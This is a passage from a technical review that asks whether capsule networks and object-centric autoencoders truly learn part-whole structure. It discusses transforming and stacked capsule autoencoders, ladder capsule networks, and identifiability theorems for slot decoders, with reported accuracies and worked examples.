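Hinton describes GLOM as an imaginary system, so his paper contains no measurements of parse trees. Modi and Rawat later made a related argument against routing. With $N$ parts and $M$ wholes, routing has to encode $N \times M$ decisions, which they think is too much to expect of gradient descent. The 2017 network has 11,520 such decisions, one for each vote. Modi and Rawat's design gives each part its own copy of the vector for the whole, but they also offer no measurements.

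### Good reconstructions in networks that fail the measurements

The clearest case of a network that reconstructs well without assigning parts is one trained by Rawlinson and colleagues, in which no capsule specialised. However, this network lacked the masking and class labels of the 2017 design, and it needed many capsules, rather than a few, to reconstruct an image.

Networks with uniform couplings are closer to the 2017 design. Their routing diversity is zero by construction, so they fail image-specific assignment. Gu and colleagues trained such a network with the usual mask and decoder, and changing single numbers in its class capsules altered the drawings clearly and recognisably. This is good evidence that a decoder can draw a digit from one class capsule without a parse tree. It doesn't settle the other criteria, which a network with uniform couplings could still meet.

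Evidence for networks with routing is weaker. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained their networks with a decoder but don't report reconstruction quality. Renzulli found that the 2017 network trained with its decoder had an entropy of 9.88 on MNIST, so almost every image had its own tree. Pruning lowered the entropy only to 9.40. He thinks the decoder makes the class capsules encode richer descriptions. When he trained a new decoder on a frozen, pruned network with low entropy, the reconstructions still changed smoothly as he altered the class capsules. Recognisable reconstructions are therefore possible with few trees, but he gives no reconstruction errors to compare the two networks. Neither a high nor a low entropy is a clear failure.

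None of these studies masked all but a few primary capsules and then measured routing diversity, viewpoint agreement or entropy in the same network. No one has yet shown a network that passes this version of the test, which is supposed to reveal parts, but fails the direct measurements.

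## Networks that reconstruct each part separately

In the 2017 network, one decoder draws the whole digit from a single vector, and it can fill in a missing stroke from its own weights. Some networks instead give each capsule a small decoder of its own and add up the results. If capsule $i$ has presence probability $p_i$ and pose $\mathbf{x}_i$, the drawing is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{g}_i(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

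where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the capsule's own decoder. Setting $p_i$ to zero removes exactly $p_i\,\mathbf{g}_i(\mathbf{x}_i)$ from the drawing and leaves every other contribution unchanged. The weights of $\mathbf{g}_i$ still store a template, but it belongs to one capsule, and the experimenter can look at it. A capsule that draws a loop is easy to tell apart from one that draws a complete 9, which the 2017 decoder makes almost impossible.

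### Transforming auto-encoders

The earliest capsule network reconstructed each part separately. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, trained a network to take an image and a desired shift, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, and redraw the image in the shifted position. Each capsule's "recognition units" compute the probability $p$ that its entity is present and the entity's position, $x$ and $y$. The network adds the shift to the position and passes the sum to the capsule's "generation units", which draw the capsule's contribution. It multiplies this contribution by $p$, so an absent entity adds nothing.

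The known shift gives $x$ and $y$ a definite meaning. Suppose a loop is at position 3 in one image and the network has to shift it by 2, while in another image it is at position 5 and the shift is 0. Both drawings should have the loop at position 5. The generation units receive only the sum $x + \Delta x$, so the capsule's outputs for the two images must differ by 2. To succeed in general, the capsule has to output the true position plus some constant. A class capsule in the 2017 network has no such constraint, because a rotation of its sixteen numbers can leave every reconstruction the same.

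Hinton and colleagues trained 30 capsules on MNIST digits, with shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. Each capsule took the whole digit as input and had 10 recognition units and 20 generation units. When they moved a digit by three pixels, a capsule's $x$ output changed by the right amount, except near the edge of the range it could represent. They then replaced the two coordinates with a 3 × 3 matrix and trained 25 capsules to rotate, rescale and shear images as well. In a third experiment, 900 capsules redrew stereo images of cars from new viewpoints, including car models that were not in the training set. They present the results of the last two experiments as pictures, without numerical errors.

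These experiments show that a capsule can learn the pose of something without anyone specifying what that something is, and it need not be a part. A shift moves the loop, the stem and the complete 9 by the same distance, so a capsule for complete 9s would do equally well. Each generation unit drew only in a small area of the image, which is some evidence that the capsules were more local than that, but a capsule's 20 generation units could together cover much of a digit. The network also has only one layer of capsules. Hinton and colleagues explain how a mouth and a nose could each predict the pose of a face, but they did not train a layer that does this.

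### Stacked capsule autoencoders

Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019), in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, added a layer for whole objects and trained the network without class labels or known shifts. On MNIST, the network has 24 part capsules. Each has a template, an 11 × 11 pixel picture that is the same for all images. An encoder takes the image and outputs, for each part capsule, a presence probability $d_m$, a pose of six numbers, and sixteen "special features" that can carry other information about the part. The decoder rotates, shifts, rescales and shears each template according to its pose and places it in the image.

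Templates can overlap, so each one also has an opacity at every pixel. Training maximises the likelihood of the image, which for greyscale pixels $y_{i,j}$ is

$$p(\mathbf{y}) = \prod_{i,j}\sum_m \pi_{m,i,j}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(y_{i,j}\mid \hat{T}_{m,i,j};\,\sigma^2\right), \qquad \pi_{m,i,j} \propto d_m\,\hat{A}_{m,i,j}$$

Here $\hat{T}_m$ is the brightness of the transformed template and $\hat{A}_m$ is its opacity. At each pixel, every part has a share $\pi$ proportional to its presence times its opacity, and the shares add up to 1. The normal density $\mathcal{N}$ is high when the real pixel's brightness is close to the template's.

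An invented example shows what happens when an experimenter removes a part. A 9 consists of a loop template with brightness 1.0 and a stem template with brightness 0.8. Both are fully present, and fully opaque wherever they have ink. A black background with an opacity of 0.1 keeps the shares defined everywhere. The drawing's brightness is the average of the templates' values, weighted by their shares.

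| Pixel | Both parts | Stem removed | Loop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the loop only | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Where loop and stem meet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| On the stem only | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

Where the loop and stem of the 9 meet, the brightness with both parts present is (1.0 + 0.8)/2.1 = 0.86. Removing the stem's capsule erases the stem and changes the loop only at the junction. In the 2017 design, masking the stem's capsule should leave the stem in the picture, because the loop's vote alone specifies the whole 9. A missing stroke is therefore much better evidence of learned part-whole structure in a stacked capsule autoencoder than in the 2017 design.

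### Wholes that predict their parts

The second stage of the network groups the parts into objects. It reverses the direction of the 2017 design, in which each part votes for the pose of the whole. An encoder based on attention takes in all the parts together and outputs a pose $\mathbf{OV}_k$ for each object capsule $k$. The object capsule then predicts where each of its parts should be. Multiplying the object's pose by a matrix $\mathbf{OP}_{k,m}$, which describes how part $m$ relates to the object, gives the predicted pose $\mathbf{V}_{k,m}$. Training maximises the likelihood of the poses $\mathbf{x}_m$ that the first stage found:

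$$\prod_m\Big[\sum_k w_{k,m}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbf{x}_m\mid \mathbf{V}_{k,m},\,\lambda_{k,m}\right)\Big]^{d_m}, \qquad \mathbf{V}_{k,m} = \mathbf{OV}_k\,\mathbf{OP}_{k,m}$$

The weight $w_{k,m}$ is large when object $k$ is probably present and probably has part $m$, and $\lambda_{k,m}$ is the spread that the object allows. The exponent $d_m$ excludes absent parts. In the model, each part comes from one object, so the network doesn't need iterative routing.

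A high likelihood at this stage is direct evidence of a spatial relation, whereas a good picture is not. Suppose a "9" capsule predicts the stem's position with a spread of one pixel. If the actual stem is three pixels to the side, the density there is $e^{-9/2}$, or about 1%, of the density at the predicted position. The network can also draw a digit from the poses that the object capsules predict. An experimenter could remove the stem's capsule from the object encoder's input and check whether the "9" capsule still predicts a stem in the right place. If it did, the network would have stored the relation between the 9 and its stem.

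Kosiorek and colleagues tested this stage separately, using points in place of image parts. Each example contained up to 11 points from at most two squares and a triangle, all randomly rotated, rescaled and shifted. The network had to assign each point to its shape without labels. The best network assigned 2.8% of the points wrongly, compared with 26% for the best network that had the same encoder but no geometric relations in its decoder. The correct parent of every point is known, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a capsule network can assign parts to wholes. But the network was given the parts and did not have to find them in an image. Levi and van der Wilk similarly found in 2025 that self-attention infers wholes well from a given set of parts.

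For images, the main results are classification accuracies. Kosiorek and colleagues listed the presence probabilities of all object capsules for each image. They grouped these lists into ten clusters and matched the clusters to the ten classes. They also used labels to train a linear classifier on the same lists.

| Use of labels | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to name the ten clusters | 98.7% | 55.3% | 25.0% |
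| To train a linear classifier | 99.0% | 67.3% | 33.5% |

The MNIST and SVHN results were among the best at the time for learning without labels. The network did poorly on CIFAR-10, which Kosiorek and colleagues attribute to its inability to model backgrounds and to templates that are too simple for real photographs. The main MNIST figure may come from digits shifted within a 40 × 40 frame, because in the ablation study, where they removed one component at a time, the full network scored 98.7% on those digits and 95.3% on ordinary MNIST.

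The ablation study also covers affNIST. All networks in this table trained on the shifted digits only.

| Version | Shifted digits | affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 98.7% | 92.2% |
| Parts in fixed positions relative to the object | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| No penalty for using too many object capsules | 88.2% | 71.3% |
| No noise added to the part capsules' presence | 82.8% | 70.7% |
| No special features | 58.7% | 44.5% |
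| Ordinary network in place of the attention encoder | 36.3% | 25.3% |

The full network's 92.2% on affNIST is impressive because it used labels only to name its clusters. Rawlinson and colleagues had reached 90% with a classifier trained on affNIST labels. Removing the special features, which encode neither presence nor pose, more than halved accuracy on affNIST, which is less encouraging for the idea that presence and pose are enough. Without these features, accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

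### Whether the templates are parts

On MNIST, the learned templates look like strokes. Training for reconstruction favors strokes because a few of them in different positions can redraw many digits, and without labels, nothing in the training favors separate strokes for each class. Most people would probably accept these templates as parts of a digit. However, the network can use each part capsule only once per image, so it needs two capsules for the two loops of an 8, even if the loops are identical.

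Strokes do not emerge on every kind of image. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *HP-Capsule*, found that a stacked capsule autoencoder trained on faces learned templates of the whole face. This is a serious problem for using reconstructions as evidence of learned parts, because the decoder draws each capsule's contribution separately, yet the contributions are not parts. The network probably gains little by storing eyes, noses and mouths separately because they keep nearly the same arrangement in every face.

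Yu and colleagues obtained local templates by adding constraints. Their decoder ignores the faint areas of a template, and their training loss penalises templates whose visible area is spread out or much larger than that of the others. This produced 75 small templates, which a second network groups into larger parts of the face. One skin template still matched both the forehead and the cheekbone, and another template highlighted both eyes. Yu and colleagues regard this as ambiguity, but it could equally count as part identity, since a left eye and a right eye are the same kind of part. In either case, the researchers imposed the idea that a part is a compact area, rather than deriving it from reconstruction.

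### Ladder capsule networks

*Ladder Capsule Network* (Jeong, Lee and Kim, 2019) keeps the class labels and primary capsules of the 2017 design but replaces routing with a prediction from the whole back to its parts. For each image, the network keeps only the $K$ most active primary capsules, with $K$ between 50 and 100, and records which ones it kept in a list of zeros and ones. Later layers train on this selection from the start, so they never receive the unusual inputs that result when an experimenter masks capsules in a trained network.

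The network combines the remaining capsules into an output for each digit. It then tries to predict the remaining capsules from that output. If $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the actual output of primary capsule $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_{i|j}$ is the prediction from class capsule $j$, the activity of the class capsule is

$$d_j = \exp\Big(-5.12\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|\mathbf{u}_{i|j}-\mathbf{u}_i\|^2\Big)$$

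Classification thus depends on how well a digit predicts its parts. With the same margin loss as the 2017 network, training pushes the average squared error below about 0.02 for the correct digit and above about 0.45 for the others.

Predicting capsule outputs tests the part-whole relation more directly than predicting pixels. A pixel decoder can draw a stem from its template regardless of the stem capsule's output. To predict that output, the network has to connect the digit's pose with the stem's pose in the given image. With $K = 70$, the network must predict 70 × 8 = 560 numbers from 16, so a close fit is possible only if the selected capsules are strongly related.

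The results suggest that this helps with new viewpoints. On affNIST, the error rate was between 12.2% and 13.2%, compared with 21% for the 2017 network. On ordinary MNIST, however, it was between 0.5% and 0.8%, at least twice the 2017 network's 0.25%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the back-prediction may explain their network's robustness, but they also changed how capsules are selected and do not test the two changes separately.

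A good fit could also have two other explanations. First, the list of selected capsules, which is an input to the prediction, may be enough to identify the digit. The network could then predict typical outputs for that selection and ignore most of the information about pose. Replacing the class capsule's output with its average for the class, while keeping the list, would show how much of the fit comes from the list. Second, the selected capsules may respond to whole digits. A "9" capsule could predict the outputs of 70 whole-digit detectors at least as easily as those of 70 stroke detectors.

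### Hiding patches instead of capsules

Another recent method, the masked capsule autoencoder, could be confused with the few-capsule test because of its name. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024), in *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, hide half of the image's patches, keep all the capsules at each visible location, and train the network to predict the missing pixels from the visible patches. After this pretraining they discard the decoder, add class capsules and train the network to classify.

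Pretraining raised accuracy from 73.1% to 82.1% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, but made no difference on MNIST. The method is useful for training, but it tests only whether one region of an image helps to predict another. A network could fill in a hidden patch of fur by continuing the texture around it, without having a capsule for any part of the dog.

### When reconstruction must separate objects

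Drawing contributions separately does not guarantee the right division, as whole-face templates show. Object-centric learning aims to describe each object in a scene by its own group of numbers, called a slot. Research in this field has established conditions under which drawing contributions separately does guarantee the right division.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders that draw each slot separately and add up the drawings. If the real images are also such sums, and each object's appearance depends on its properties in a sufficiently nonlinear way, perfect reconstruction recovers the correct slots. In the paper's example of two moving balls, each slot encodes the position of one ball, though possibly not in the usual coordinates.

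Their decoder can also draw combinations that were missing from training, such as both balls high up at once. This resembles reuse, but reuse in a capsule network also requires the encoder to recognise the new combination. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that autoencoders generalise to new combinations if the decoder has a suitable structure and training also keeps the encoder consistent with it. The guarantee for additive decoders does not directly cover stacked capsule autoencoders. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that decoders are not additive if they divide each pixel among the slots in shares that add up to 1.

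Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, prove a related theorem with a stricter condition on pixels. In plain words, it assumes the following:

- Every scene has the same number of objects, and the same number of properties describes each one. Some combinations of properties may be rare, but none is impossible.
- The properties determine the image, the image determines the properties, and both relations are smooth.
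- Each pixel depends on at most one object, though which object it is can change from scene to scene.
- No object's pixels divide into two groups that depend on separate information.
- The learned network loses no information, has exactly as many numbers as there are properties, and also lets each pixel depend on at most one slot.

Under these assumptions, each learned slot describes exactly one object. The proof relies on the limited number of values each slot can hold. Suppose two objects have three properties each, and two slots hold three numbers each. The left half of each object depends on two of its properties and the right half also depends on two, so the halves share one. A slot would need four numbers to describe the left halves of both objects, but it has only three. The fourth assumption excludes the case where the left half depends on one property and the right half on the other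 two. In that case, a slot could describe the left half of one object and the right half of the other with exactly three numbers.

Brady and colleagues also tested three existing types of object-centric network on images of two to four simple shapes. The slots generally matched the objects better when the reconstruction error was low and few pixels depended on several slots. But each slot had 16 numbers for a shape with only five properties, and the slots also held information about other objects, which the decoder apparently did not use. A clean reconstruction of one object therefore does not prove that its slot describes only that object.

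The theorem does not extend to the parts of an object. The loop and the stem of a 9 share a slant, a stroke thickness and a position, so their pixels do not depend on separate information. Under the theorem, both therefore belong in the same slot, which is much like a class capsule and has no unit for the loop or the stem. Treating each stroke as a separate object doesn't help, because the first assumption would require 9s whose loop and stem are in opposite corners of the image. The additive theorem is more flexible about which combinations occur, so a network that meets its assumptions might recover strokes from images that are true sums of strokes, but the result would be a list of strokes with no unit for the 9 they form.

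*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts, so a concept's parts stay together. For example, the halves of a car must move together, whereas the street need not change when the car moves. The paper shows that both earlier theorems about decoders are special cases of this principle, and it extends the proofs to objects with more complex interactions, such as reflections of one object on another. One could perhaps apply the principle twice, first to separate the digits in a scene and then, with a higher limit on complexity, to separate the strokes in each digit, but the proofs cover only a single division into slots. Brady and colleagues had already named part-whole hierarchies as a possible extension of their 2023 theorem.
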